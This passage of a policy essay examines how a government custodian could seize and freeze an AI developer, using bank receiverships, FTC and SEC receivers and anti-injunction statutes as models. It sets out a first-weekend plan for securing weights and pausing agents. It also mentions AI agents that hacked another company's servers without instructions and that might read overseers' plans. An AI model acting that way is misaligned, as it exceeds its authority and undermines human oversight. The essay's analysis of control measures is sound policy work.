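A false alarm is expensive. A full freeze would cost the example firm about $82 million of revenue a day, or nearly $1.5 billion if it lasted 18 days, as the June controls did. A development freeze would leave revenue alone at first, but the firm would still owe about $33 million a day under contract for idle training computers. Some customers and researchers would leave for good, even if the government apologized.

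One way to set the threshold is to halt the work when the cost of the halt is less than the damage from a disaster multiplied by the chance that the halt prevents it. If an 18-day freeze cost $1.5 billion and had a 1% chance of preventing the disaster, it would be worthwhile if the disaster would cause more than $150 billion in damage. At a 10% chance, that figure falls to $15 billion. Officials would rarely know the chance to within a factor of ten, so the calculation is more useful for identifying their disagreements than for resolving them.

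The formula also fails if the possible damage is unlimited, because any chance above zero would then justify a halt. Winter and Bullock consider this argument and reply that the benefits of AI may be just as large, for instance if it prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. A law therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence, however bad the feared outcome.

Acting late can cause greater, irreversible harm because a custodian cannot recover weights that someone has already copied. Winter and Bullock add that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. If they start only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

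Their argument supports preparing early, but not necessarily taking over companies early. Congress could create the office, the right to inspect and the legal procedure in advance while keeping the grounds for custody narrow. Critics worry that an agency with this power would look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock accept the concern and rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agency. That supervision is less reassuring when the White House is making the threats.

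### What current proposals would authorize

None of the main proposals in Washington would create a custodian.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without taking part in the testing. The example firm earns $1 million in about 18 minutes. The department would also send Congress options for dealing with superintelligence, possibly including nationalization, but the bill would not let the department take over a company. Winter and Bullock observe that people have treated the bill as a political message with no serious chance of passing.

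ARI's blueprint has the most detailed emergency power. Senior officials named in the statute could order a developer to halt training, internal use or release, to adopt particular safeguards, or to withdraw a model from service. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

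This is a workable trigger for a stop order, and its 72-hour limit would keep the example firm's loss from a hasty mistake to about $250 million. ARI would also require developers to write the conditions for stopping into their safety plans, so that work stops automatically during a dispute over safeguards. In each case the company's managers would carry out the halt. The emergency power includes no way to replace managers who fail to do so, and Congress could add custody for such cases.

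Winter and Bullock favor reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government testing and better security for model weights, and chose not to propose wider emergency powers. They think the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows the problem with widening those powers, because the government seemed to be punishing a company over a contract by abusing the same powers it might need in a real emergency. Their caution is reasonable, but if the emergency comes before Congress has acted, the president will have only existing laws to use.

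The administration's own review is at an early stage. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter on October 15, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to advise the president. The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability," the part where custody would most naturally come up.

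The task force will study existing laws and possible steps by Congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that it will consider whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late reports or "a failure to take responsibility," but they have no power to replace the managers of a company that ignores them.

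## Court-appointed receivers over companies that are not banks

Two federal agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can already ask a judge to place an ordinary company they are suing in the custody of a receiver while the case goes on. The SEC polices the sale of stocks and other investments, and the FTC protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. The receiver, usually a private lawyer, answers to the judge, who decides what the receiver may do.

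### From the complaint to the receiver's report

The agency starts by filing a complaint that accuses the company of breaking a particular law. The receivership depends on that lawsuit, so an agency cannot ask for a receiver merely because it thinks a company needs one.

The agency may file an emergency motion at the same time, without telling the company. The FTC did this in 2019 against a group of debt collectors in Charlotte. The judge found that the FTC was likely to win and that the defendants might hide or destroy assets and records if warned (U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, *Temporary Restraining Order with an Asset Freeze, Appointment of Receiver*, 2019). An emergency order made without notice normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

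Some judges are uneasy about acting without first telling the defendant. The FTC's statute allows a temporary restraining order "after notice to the defendant." In the U.S. District Court's *FTC v Success by health amended tro* (2020), the judge had "some concern" about acting without notice but did so, citing the regional appeals court's reading of the statute.

The emergency order also freezes the company's assets, including those that outsiders hold. In the Charlotte case, banks and cloud storage companies had to preserve the defendants' assets and files and prevent anyone from removing or altering them. A similar order would require the example firm's three cloud providers to keep its model weights where they were. It might not stop the models from running, since running a model does not alter the stored file.

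The Charlotte order appointed a temporary receiver, who could remove any director or employee, change locks and passwords, disconnect computers from the internet and hire technical specialists. U.S. marshals could use reasonable force to help. A custodian of an AI developer would need much the same powers immediately after taking control.

The receiver then has ten days to file copies of the complaint and the appointment order in every other federal district where the company has property. Under *28 U.S.C. § 754* (FindLaw, 2024), a receiver who misses a district loses control of the property there. The judge can usually fix this by reappointing the receiver, which starts a new ten days. The delay may not matter for a warehouse, but someone could copy the weights in the meantime. The example firm's cloud providers may keep copies in many districts and move them automatically, so filing in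 all 94 would be safest. The statute does not cover copies abroad.

While the receivership lasts, the order normally bars creditors, shareholders and the company's own officers from suing over its property or putting it into bankruptcy. The Charlotte order made exceptions for criminal cases and for government agencies enforcing regulations.

The receiver must report to the judge before the next hearing. In FTC cases, the report covers the company's assets and debts and whether the business can operate lawfully and profitably. At the hearing, a company that had no warning gets its first chance to contest the takeover. If the agency wins, the judge issues a preliminary injunction, which can keep the receiver in place until the case ends. The receiver is paid from the company's assets, subject to the judge's approval.

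### The Stanford receivership

Stanford International Bank was based in Antigua and sold certificates of deposit to about 18,000 investors. Its owner, Allen Stanford, ran it as a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. American regulators had neither chartered the bank nor insured its deposits, so the FDIC could not take it over.

The SEC sued on February 16, 2009 (SEC, 2025), and asked the court to take custody of the Stanford companies and put a court officer in control (Judge Higginbotham's appeals opinion, 2019). The judge appointed Ralph Janvey as receiver. On February 17, Janvey's lawyer, Kevin Sadler, entered the Houston office with dozens of federal agents, according to *Stanford Fraud Receiver Recovery Approaches $1 Billion* (Curriden, 2021). By this measure, a court receivership is fast enough for an AI company, at least if the judge is willing and the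 agency has already prepared its case.

Sadler said the receiver found only $63 million in a bank that should have held more than $7 billion, Insurance Journal (2021) reported. With little left to manage, Janvey spent years recovering money from others, including banks that had done business with Stanford. The largest settlement, with Toronto-Dominion Bank in 2023, was for $1.205 billion, according to LPF Law's *Examiner* (2026). In total, Janvey recovered $2.8 billion, of which more than $2.1 billion was payable to investors. These totals come from the *Joint Reply Brief of Appellants* (2026), in which his outside law firm, Baker Botts, argued for higher fees.

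The work took more than 540,000 hours. Before investors received their first payment, the receivership had spent $52.1 million on professional fees and $50.3 million on other expenses, according to Financial Advisor's *Allen Stanford Victims May Get Some Money Back Finally*. The judge held back part of each bill, $29.8 million in all, until the results were clear. In October 2025 he released half of that. The firms had asked for about $43 million, including compensation for the delay, and their appeal was still pending in June 2026. The SEC says the firms had already collected about 80% of their fees, which would put the total bill at roughly $150 million, though Baker Botts questions that percentage.

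The court entered final judgments in January 2025, nearly 16 years after the SEC sued. The case had paused during Stanford's criminal trial, according to the Fifth Circuit (2026). A receivership can therefore last long enough to halt a project for years, but this one lasted because Janvey kept finding money to collect. Liquidators in Antigua ran a separate process, which had paid creditors about $133 million by May 2025, according to Stanford International Bank's *Twentieth report of the JLs* (2025). If the example firm kept a copy of its weights abroad, an American receiver might likewise have to deal with a foreign custodian.

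### The power to suspend operations

FTC receiverships include a power much closer to a halt. The Charlotte order lets the receiver suspend operations that, in the receiver's judgment, "cannot be continued legally and profitably." The business has to be both legal and profitable, so the receiver may stop an illegal business even if it is very profitable. The receiver can do this without asking the judge again and has no duty to find a buyer or make the company viable again.

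Thomas McNamara used the same power in 2018 against AmeriTech Financial and two related companies, which charged student loan borrowers for help with their paperwork. The judge had appointed him partly to separate the lawful parts of the business from the unlawful ones. McNamara (2018), in *Preliminary Report of Receiver*, describes taking over the main office at 10 a.m. on November 30, the day after his appointment. He sent home all but two of the nine employees there, and by that evening a manager had suspended customer billing.

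He and his team then spent three weeks interviewing staff, reading internal messages and listening to sales calls. They found that sales agents still encouraged customers to exaggerate their family size, which lowered their loan payments. About 93% of customers had also joined a membership program that offered little of value. The program had earned $25.5 million, while the rest of the business had lost $3.3 million. McNamara concluded that helping people with loan paperwork was legal, but these companies could not make money without breaking the law. By December 21 he had suspended all operations and was preparing to close the companies permanently.

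McNamara stopped the business without taking over its sales work, but he still had to notify its customers. Three employees telephoned about 250 customers with upcoming deadlines, and McNamara posted notices telling the others to contact their loan companies. An AI developer's custodian might similarly have to warn customers and help them move to other services before switching off a model.

But McNamara arrived after a contested court case, and the owner, Brandon Frere, knew a ruling was near. Frere withdrew $400,000 minutes before the court issued the injunction, and his relatives and a former employee had returned only $31,500 of it by the time of the report. A receiver can trace and recover money, but not copied model weights.

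Simple Health's receiver took possession of the business and shut it down on November 1, 2018, almost two weeks before the first scheduled hearing, according to Simple Health Receivership's *Receivers Fourth Interim Report* (2023). In *The Receiver's First Interim Report*, Perlman (2017) recommended that an invention-marketing company stay closed because it could not operate both lawfully and profitably.

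Of the existing powers, this one probably comes closest to letting a state stop an AI developer without running it. But it would not help much with the example firm as things stand. Training a dangerous model is not in itself illegal and the firm makes money, so a receiver who applied the test honestly would have to let the training continue.

### Delaware custodians and TransPerfect

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a statute, 8 Del. C. 226, lets a court appoint a custodian at a stockholder's request. The stockholder must show that stockholders as a group cannot elect directors, that a deadlocked board threatens the business with irreparable injury, or that the company has abandoned its business. The custodian's authority is "to continue the business of the corporation and not to liquidate" it, unless the company has abandoned its business or the court orders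 otherwise.

The best-known example is TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, were bitterly divided. Elting owned half the shares, and Shawe and his mother owned the rest. Elting went to court in 2014. In 2015 the judge, Andre Bouchard, ordered a sale and appointed Robert Pincus as custodian to oversee it, with the power to break ties between the founders. The company kept operating throughout, and Shawe bought Elting's half for $385 million in 2018.

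If the example firm's board were evenly split over whether to stop training, a stockholder could ask a court to appoint a custodian with the deciding vote. The government could not apply unless it owned shares. The custodian's default duty would be to continue the business, which for an AI developer normally includes training the next model. Delaware's judges can order something else, but in TransPerfect's case they ordered a sale, which for an AI developer would transfer the model weights to a new owner.

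### What an agency could accuse an AI developer of

The FTC's easiest case would be deception. State AG Report's *FTC Presses Pause on Alleged E-Commerce Business Opportunity Scheme* describes a case in which the agency accused Click Profit of misleading customers about their likely earnings and the company's technology, and asked for a receiver. The FTC could bring a similar claim if the example firm promised customers that it tested every model for dangerous abilities but skipped the tests. The firm could respond by running the tests or withdrawing the promise, and then continue training. The claim would not apply to a developer that openly admitted its model was dangerous, because it would not be deceiving anyone.

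The FTC can also act against unfair practices, a power that comes closer to covering dangerous ones. It must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. In a data-security case against a medical laboratory, LabMD, the FTC argued that a small chance of a very large injury could meet the "likely" requirement. An appeals court doubted that reading in 2016, when it put the FTC's order on hold. So a 1% chance of a $150 billion disaster might not count as a likely injury, even if it justified a halt on economic grounds.

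The SEC could accuse a developer of misleading investors, for example by hiding a serious loss of control over its agents. But a receiver appointed in such a case is supposed to protect investors, and locking away the weights could destroy most of the value of their shares, on top of what they had already lost through the fraud.

After an incident like the one in July, the government or the company whose servers were attacked might use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law generally requires intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove if the developer's agents broke in without instructions. The case would be stronger if the managers knew what the agents were doing and let them continue.

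Whatever the accusation, the judge would need a reason to include the weights in the receivership. In *Netsphere v. Baron* (2012), the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that a receivership must concern property that is part of the underlying dispute, and that milder remedies must be inadequate. The same court threw out an SEC receivership in 2023 so that the trial judge could reconsider it under these standards. It later upheld a narrower version, limited to companies that had received or benefited from the proceeds of the alleged fraud, as Judge Stewart recounts in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Timothy Barton* (2026).

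A false advertisement has little to do with a model's weights, but the connection is much closer if the developer trained the model on unlawfully obtained data. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete models it had built from users' photos after misleading them about facial recognition. But a developer can train a dangerous model without committing that kind of violation, by using lawfully obtained data.

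A judge might also prefer to order the managers to stop training, perhaps with a court monitor to check that they did, and appoint a receiver only if they disobeyed. A receiver might also sell the weights. Timothy Barton, the defendant in the SEC case, asked the appeals court to bar receivers from selling real estate before final judgment except in an emergency. Stewart found no law to support such a rule, so a judge who wanted to prevent a sale of the weights would have to forbid it explicitly.

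Finally, the agency might lose the case or settle it. A solvent developer could settle within weeks by paying a penalty and promising to change its advertising, and the receiver would then hand back the company and its models.

Congress could remove the main obstacle by making it illegal to train certain models without permission. A receiver could then suspend the training as unlawful and leave the rest of the business open. Congress would also have to specify what happens to the models after the lawsuit, because the company would get them back unless a separate order kept them locked away.

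## Taking control in a weekend

A court receiver can enter a company's offices the day after a judge signs the order, but still has to get into its vaults, accounts and computers. The FDIC has the most practice at this, since more than 3,500 banks have failed since 1933. It takes over a bank on Friday evening and reopens it on Monday morning, a procedure that *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) compares to a factory assembly line.

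### How the FDIC closes a bank

The process begins when the authority that chartered the bank, either a state regulator or the federal Comptroller of the Currency, warns the FDIC that the bank may fail. If the bank is running short of capital, preparing and selling it generally takes 90 days or less, according to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*. The FDIC sends people to collect the bank's ledger, contracts and leases, and details of its computer systems. They also meet the directors and ask them to let possible buyers inspect the bank.

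The FDIC then approaches healthy banks in confidence. Those that sign a confidentiality agreement can study the failing bank's records on a secure website (a virtual data room) and submit sealed bids. The FDIC must choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, and the winner signs the contract before the bank closes. The handbook recommends taking bids one or two weeks before the closing. Consumerist's *Your Bank Is Dead Quick Call the Hypnotist* (2008) describes a tighter schedule that year, when bids for a Friday closing were usually due by noon on Tuesday and the winner heard that day.

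Depositors who learned of the plan would withdraw their money, so the team works in secret. To close a bank called California Heritage, 50 FDIC employees gathered at a hotel in small groups, wearing casual clothes to avoid attention, and few had received even a day's notice (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Closings are sometimes called off because the bank's board finds the money to save it at the last minute. One closing manager said this had happened at least six times in three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDIC Moves In Quickly, Quietly, Efficiently*.

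The FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships* sets out a fixed order for the legal steps on closing day. The bank loses its charter, then closes, and then the FDIC becomes its receiver. The whole bank goes into the receivership, and the FDIC immediately passes on whatever the buyer has agreed to take. The exact hour can affect a depositor's insurance coverage. FDIC staff recall a widow who feared losing more than half of her savings because the insurance limit is lower for one person than for a couple. Her husband had died at 10:15 p.m. on the day of the closing, but the FDIC determined ownership as of 3 p.m., so the insurance covered them both.

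The team then takes custody of the premises and records and posts notices. The *Proforma Manual*, a 2011 internal guide that the FDIC (2017) released on request, assigns the work. A facilities manager secures the buildings and inventories the vaults, while computer specialists secure the systems and download account records. Investigators look for misconduct, and a payroll manager handles the bank's employees, many of whom now work temporarily for the FDIC. At each branch, an FDIC representative gives the staff a "closing speech" and makes sure they finish the day's work, according to the agency's newsletter (FDIC 2026). The team relies on these employees for information missing from the records. Consumerist reported that the FDIC had hired hypnotists to help bank staff remember vault codes.

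Over the weekend, accountants check each balance against documents, correct it up to the time of closing, and divide the assets and debts between the buyer and the receivership. The buyer usually reopens the branches on the next business day, and insured depositors automatically become its customers. If there is no buyer, the FDIC can pay the depositors or set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank it controls, to carry on the business until it can be sold.

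### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, had $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. Its supervisors had been slow to act on its weaknesses. On Wednesday, March 8, the bank announced a large loss on securities and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and were expected to take about $100 billion more on Friday. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning, without waiting for the end of the business day.

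The FDIC had put Silicon Valley Bank on a watch list 323 days earlier but learned only on Thursday that it might fail. The agency's planning documents allowed up to 90 days for the last stage before a closing, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024). The FDIC had one day, which left no time to find a buyer. The 50 people at California Heritage also had short notice, but the FDIC usually prepares a closing for weeks before it summons the team.

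On Friday, the FDIC moved the insured deposits to a Deposit Insurance National Bank, a bank with limited powers that gives depositors access to their insured money. Most of the deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so many companies were unsure they could meet payroll. On Sunday, the government used an emergency exception to the least-cost rule to guarantee all the deposits. The FDIC then transferred them, with nearly all the assets, to a bridge bank that opened on Monday. First Citizens bought most of the bridge bank's business on March 26.

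The weekend was therefore long enough for the FDIC to take control and reopen the bank, but not to find a permanent owner. Customers kept leaving the bridge bank while the FDIC looked for one. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025), now the FDIC's chairman, calls this the "melting ice cube" problem and argues for a sale over the closing weekend wherever possible. More time helped with First Republic, which failed seven weeks later. The FDIC marketed it for four days and sold it to JPMorgan Chase on the day it closed, without a bridge bank.

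The inspector general's findings about computers are the most relevant to taking over an AI project. Before the failures, FDIC staff had concluded that their methods for securing a failed bank's systems would not scale to a large bank. In February 2023, 28 of the 97 positions in the branch that plans large closings were vacant. When the banks failed, the FDIC managed partly by using the banks' own systems and staff. This worked because the employees cooperated. A custodian appointed over defiant managers could not count on that cooperation.

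### Why the FDIC can move so fast

Examiners have usually studied a bank for years before it fails, so the FDIC arrives knowing roughly what the bank owns and how it operates. The FDIC can also take control without a prior hearing. The Comptroller, for example, may appoint a receiver for a national bank without notice, and the owners can go to court only afterwards.

The appointment itself then transfers control to the FDIC by operation of law. The FDIC can transfer the bank's property without the consent of a court or the other parties to the bank's contracts. Unlike a court receiver, it does not have to file in each district where the bank has assets.

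The FDIC has permanent staff who have closed banks before, but keeping them ready is expensive when few banks fail. The agency cut its staff between 1994 and 2008 and accepted the risk of having too few if failures rose. It is now training employees from other divisions to help with large closings.

Banks are also easier to hand over than unusual businesses, because a buyer already knows how to run checking accounts and home loans. A former employee of Humboldt Merchant Services, a bank's card-payments unit, recalled in The Green Sheet that the buyers of the bank's branches didn't take the unit, so the FDIC kept it.

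An agency responsible for AI developers would start with none of the FDIC's advantages. Congress could pass a short law that removes the need for a prior hearing and transfers control automatically, but the agency would need years to develop examiners and experienced staff. If it only had to hold the models, though, it would not need to find a buyer, which takes up much of the FDIC's work before a bank closing.

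### Resolution plans

Congress and regulators have tried to give the FDIC more of this knowledge in advance by making large banks write resolution plans, often called living wills. Each plan describes how the authorities could wind up the bank without causing wider damage.

Large banks file two kinds of resolution plan, or "living will." The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest banking groups to show how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy. A separate FDIC rule covers the insured bank itself and focuses on what the agency would need as receiver. The 2012 version of that rule applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets (Murton and Sweeney, *Final Rule to Revise 12 C.F.R. § 360.10*, 2024). In 2025, the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones filed plans under Dodd-Frank, and 12 large insured banks filed under the FDIC rule (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies release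 'living wills' for largest banks*, 2025).

Silicon Valley Bank had filed a plan for its own failure in 2022. Zhang argues that regulators ignored it, along with the Dodd-Frank power to take over a failing financial company, because both tools deal with one company at a time, and the danger by that weekend was a run on many banks, which called for a promise covering all of them. He adds that officials in a panic rarely risk an untried tool, since a mistake could put millions of people out of work. They prefer what has worked before, which in March 2023 meant guarantees and emergency loans. He proposes extending the Dodd-Frank system to somewhat smaller institutions, where regulators could practice at lower risk.

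Comptroller Jonathan Gould, by contrast, called in January 2026 for a sweeping rules review that could end the plans filed with the FDIC, as Jon Hill (2026) reported in *OCC's Gould Takes Aim At Resolution Planning 'Industry'*.

The FDIC's explanation of its 2024 rule in the Federal Register supports keeping resolution plans. The agency wrote that the speed of the 2023 failures was harder to handle because the agency lacked important planning information. According to Banking Dive, Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, argued in 2024 that an orderly closing is far better than a bailout, but conceded that people would doubt whether the largest banks could be closed this way until someone did it.

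The FDIC's current leaders want to keep the plans but shorten them. In April 2025 the agency waived some of the required content to focus on a weekend sale or a short period of operation (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). In June 2026 its chairman proposed lower insurance fees for larger banks that could quickly fill a data room or give the FDIC access to their systems before a failure, according to Orrick's *FDIC's Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026). His example is the list of key employees. A list written into a plan is soon out of date, so he would rather know that the bank can produce a correct one on the day it fails.

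His approach suits an AI developer better than a long written plan would, because the developer's models, agents and accounts change every day. Zhang's warning applies too, since an agency that had never taken over an AI company would probably hesitate to do so for the first time during an emergency. Taking over small, harmless developers for practice would be hard to justify, but the agency could rehearse with companies that agreed to it.

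### What the custodian must know beforehand

Suppose Congress had created such an agency, with a right to inspect and a mandate to hold and secure the models. Before entering the example firm, the agency would need current answers to several questions:

- Where is every copy of the weights, including partly trained models, backups and copies on researchers' machines?
- Who holds administrator accounts, which can change permissions and create other accounts, at the firm and its three cloud providers?
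- Which of the 20,000 agents are running, what can they reach, and what can restart them?
- Which computers serve customers, and which train models?
- Who at each cloud provider can act on an order at any hour?

The agency could send requests at irregular intervals and require the firm to answer each one within an hour. Inspectors would check a sample of the answers against the cloud providers' records. Routine requests would also help keep a planned takeover secret, because the request before it would look like all the others.

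Secrecy would be harder to keep than at a bank. The FDIC can talk to a failing bank's directors because they usually have nothing to save by resisting, but the example firm's directors might warn the managers or the researchers. The firm's AI agents may also be able to read its email and internal messages, so the agency should keep its plans off the firm's systems.

Friday evening would be a poor time to start because, unlike a bank, an AI project does not close for the weekend. Customers use its models at all hours, and agents keep running after the staff go home. The staff who understand the systems are also easiest to find on a weekday morning. Regulators already vary the day when they have a reason. They closed BankUnited on a Thursday in May 2009 so that its buyers could open before a holiday weekend, according to American Banker's *Failures That Couldn't Wait for Friday*. An AI custodian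 might enter on Friday morning, while the staff are at work, and use the quieter weekend to check what it has found.

### The first weekend at the example firm

This hypothetical timetable assumes a development freeze, in which released models stay in service. In a full freeze, the custodian would also shut off those models in the first hour, unless customers such as hospitals needed time to switch.

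| Time | What must happen | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | The custodian serves the order on the firm and all three cloud providers at once. The providers block copying and deletion of weights, replace the administrator accounts and stop training. The custodian pauses all agents except those on a short list that keep the service running. | A large transfer leaves the firm's storage. Someone logs in with an old account. A stopped job starts again. |
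| First day | The custodian meets the staff, collects devices and access keys, and compares every copy of the weights with the inventory. It tells customers which models will stay available. | A copy is missing, or one turns up that was not on the list. Nobody can explain who uses an account. |
| First weekend | Specialists review the paused agents and restart only those that permitted work needs. They compare the providers' computing records with that work, and check that the released models are unchanged. | The firm uses more computing than its permitted work explains. A released model's files have changed. |
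| Monday morning | The custodian gives the court a signed inventory, a list of exceptions and an account of anything still missing. | The inventory has gaps, or customers lose a service that was supposed to continue. |

So much has to happen in the first hour because a model's weights can be copied quickly. If they took up two terabytes, someone could copy them in about 27 minutes over an ordinary fast connection of ten gigabits per second.

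The custodian would also depend on three companies acting at the same time. If each provider had a 95% chance of carrying out the order within the hour, the chance that at least one was late would be about one in seven. Rehearsals could improve those odds, as could a legal duty to act on the order first and dispute it later.

The custodian should pause nearly all the agents first and decide later which to restart, because reviewing them one by one would take too long. If a specialist needed 15 minutes for each, 20,000 agents would require 5,000 hours of work. A team the size of the one at California Heritage, working 12 hours a day on Saturday and Sunday, would have 1,200 hours, enough to review 4,800 agents. Pausing the agents could break something that customers rely on if the firm's list omitted an agent that repairs the service.

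The computing records are the closest thing to a bank's ledger. Half of the firm's computing spending goes to training, so usage should fall by about half when training stops. If it fell only to 55% of its normal level, the unexplained 5% would be worth $1.2 billion a year, or about $3.3 million a day. Two days of that computing would cost more than the final training run of DeepSeek's base model apparently did. But customers' use also falls at weekends, which could hide a gap this size, so the specialists would have to match individual jobs to permitted work rather than rely on the total.

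An administrator who copied the weights could also delete the firm's record of the copying, so the custodian should take its records from the cloud providers. Even those records would not show a copy made weeks earlier on a machine outside the providers' networks. A bank's accountants can usually tell by Monday whether the books balance, but an AI custodian could truthfully report only that it controls every copy it has found.

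## Keeping control when the owners go to court

By the Monday after a takeover, the example firm's lawyers would probably ask a judge for an injunction, a court order telling the custodian to stop or to give the company back. If the judge granted it, the managers could regain the weights within days. Congress has largely removed this risk for the custodians of banks and mortgage companies by barring most injunctions against them and leaving the owners to claim money afterwards.

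### What the two statutes forbid

The FDIC's protection from court interference is in 12 U.S.C. 1821(j), and FHFA's is in section 4617(f). Under section 4617(f), "no court may take any action to restrain or affect" FHFA's exercise of its powers as conservator or receiver, unless section 4617 itself provides for a lawsuit or FHFA's director asks the court to act. In *Telematics International Inc. v. NEMLC* (1992), the appeals court said Congress wanted the FDIC to be able to move quickly and without undue interruption.

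The word "affect" makes the bar very broad. Citing it, courts have refused to declare that a custodian broke the law or to undo a completed deal. The bar can also cover an order against a third party, if obeying the order would interfere with the custodian's work. Under a similar law for AI, the example firm's owners could not get around the custodian by asking a judge to make a cloud provider unlock the weights.

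The bar can even defeat an existing court order. On August 13, 2009, Bank of America obtained an order that stopped Colonial Bank from selling or moving certain loans. Alabama's regulator appointed the FDIC as Colonial's receiver the next day, and the FDIC asked the judge to dissolve the order. In *Bank of America National Ass'n v. Colonial Bank*, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, sided with the FDIC. Bank of America could still file a claim for its money with the receiver.

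A custodian has this protection only while it acts within its powers. In *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1994), preservationists tried to stop the FDIC from selling a historic building in Dallas, arguing that the sale broke a preservation law. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to intervene because selling property is an ordinary part of a receiver's job. It could have intervened if the FDIC had exceeded its statutory or constitutional powers. A custodian is therefore usually safe from an injunction even if it uses a power badly or breaks another law while using it.

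Constitutional claims usually survive too, because courts expect a clear statement from Congress before concluding that it has barred them. In *Sierra Club Lone Star Chapter v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1993), another appeals court took the same approach to a judge's general power to issue injunctions.

### Challenging the appointment itself

Owners who think the government had no grounds to appoint a custodian have a separate remedy. Section 4617 gives the company 30 days to sue, in its home district or in Washington. The judge must dismiss the case or order the agency to remove itself. The agency stays in control during the case because the section does not provide for suspending the appointment.

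Only the company may bring this suit, but the custodian now has the powers of its directors. Courts in bank cases have let ousted directors sue in the bank's name for this one purpose. The directors still need money for lawyers and access to the company's records, both of which the custodian controls. An AI law would need to guarantee the directors both, because without them the right to sue could be of little use.

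Title II of Dodd-Frank, the law for failing financial companies, puts court review before the takeover. If the company's board does not consent, the Treasury secretary files a sealed petition with the federal trial court in Washington. The company gets notice and a confidential hearing. The judge considers only whether the secretary was arbitrary in finding that the company is a financial company in default or in danger of default. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically. The company can appeal, but no court may suspend the receivership during the appeal.

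A judge can find out in a day whether a developer turned away inspectors, but probably can't decide in that time whether a new model is dangerous. Someone at the example firm could also copy the weights dozens of times in a day, so an AI version would have to make the cloud providers block copying before the company received notice.

### Perry Capital v. Mnuchin

The main tests of section 4617(f) came from a 2012 amendment to the Treasury's agreement with FHFA, which was acting for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. According to a Justice Department brief to the Supreme Court (2020), the amendment replaced the Treasury's fixed dividends with quarterly ones tied to the companies' net worth. This profit sweep left other shareholders with almost no prospect of dividends.

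The hedge fund Perry Capital and other investors argued that a conservator has to conserve a company, so FHFA had no power to give away profits that the companies needed to rebuild their capital. They also argued that the Treasury's authority to buy the companies' securities had expired and that both agencies had acted arbitrarily. Other shareholders claimed that the amendment breached their contracts and FHFA's duties to them.

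The trial judge, Royce Lamberth, dismissed all the claims in 2014, and the D.C. Circuit mostly agreed in 2017. The majority reasoned that a conservator may renegotiate a company's financing, that FHFA did not have to rebuild capital because the statute says "may", and that FHFA's motives did not matter. The bar also covered the claims against the Treasury, since canceling its side of the agreement would have canceled FHFA's. But the court revived some contract claims for damages, because making a custodian pay money does not stop it from acting.

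Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented from most of this. She thought FHFA had to choose between acting as conservator and acting as receiver, and stay within that role. In her view, it had begun to wind the companies down while still calling itself a conservator, which let it avoid a receiver's duties to creditors and shareholders.

### Collins v. Yellen

Three other shareholders sued in Texas in 2016, again arguing that FHFA had exceeded its powers. They added a constitutional claim that FHFA's single director, whom the president could remove only for cause, had too much power for an official who did not answer to the president. The full appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi let the claim about FHFA's powers go ahead and agreed with the constitutional claim, but refused to cancel the amendment.

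In June 2021, all nine Supreme Court justices rejected the claim that FHFA had exceeded its powers. Justice Samuel Alito relied on the clause that allows action in the best interests of the company "or the Agency." He concluded that a conservator may rehabilitate a company in a way that is not best for the company, if this benefits the agency and therefore the public it serves.

The companies had repeatedly borrowed from the Treasury just to pay the Treasury its fixed dividends, which left less support for a future crisis. The amendment ended this cycle and protected the mortgage market, but it left the shareholders worse off. Alito claimed only that a conservator was allowed to make this choice, whether or not it was a good business decision.

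Seven justices agreed that the limit on removing the director was unconstitutional. This helped the shareholders little, because the officials who adopted and carried out the amendment had held office lawfully. To get relief, they had to prove that the limit itself had harmed them, for example by stopping a president from replacing a director who supported the amendment. The lower courts later rejected that claim.

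President Biden replaced the director on the day of the ruling. If Congress put a single director in charge of an AI custody agency, a president could likewise dismiss that director for refusing to restart a model.

### Whether the bar would protect a halt

*Collins* strengthens the case for a temporary development freeze as part of a rescue, because the owners could not get an injunction by showing that the conservator put public safety ahead of profits.

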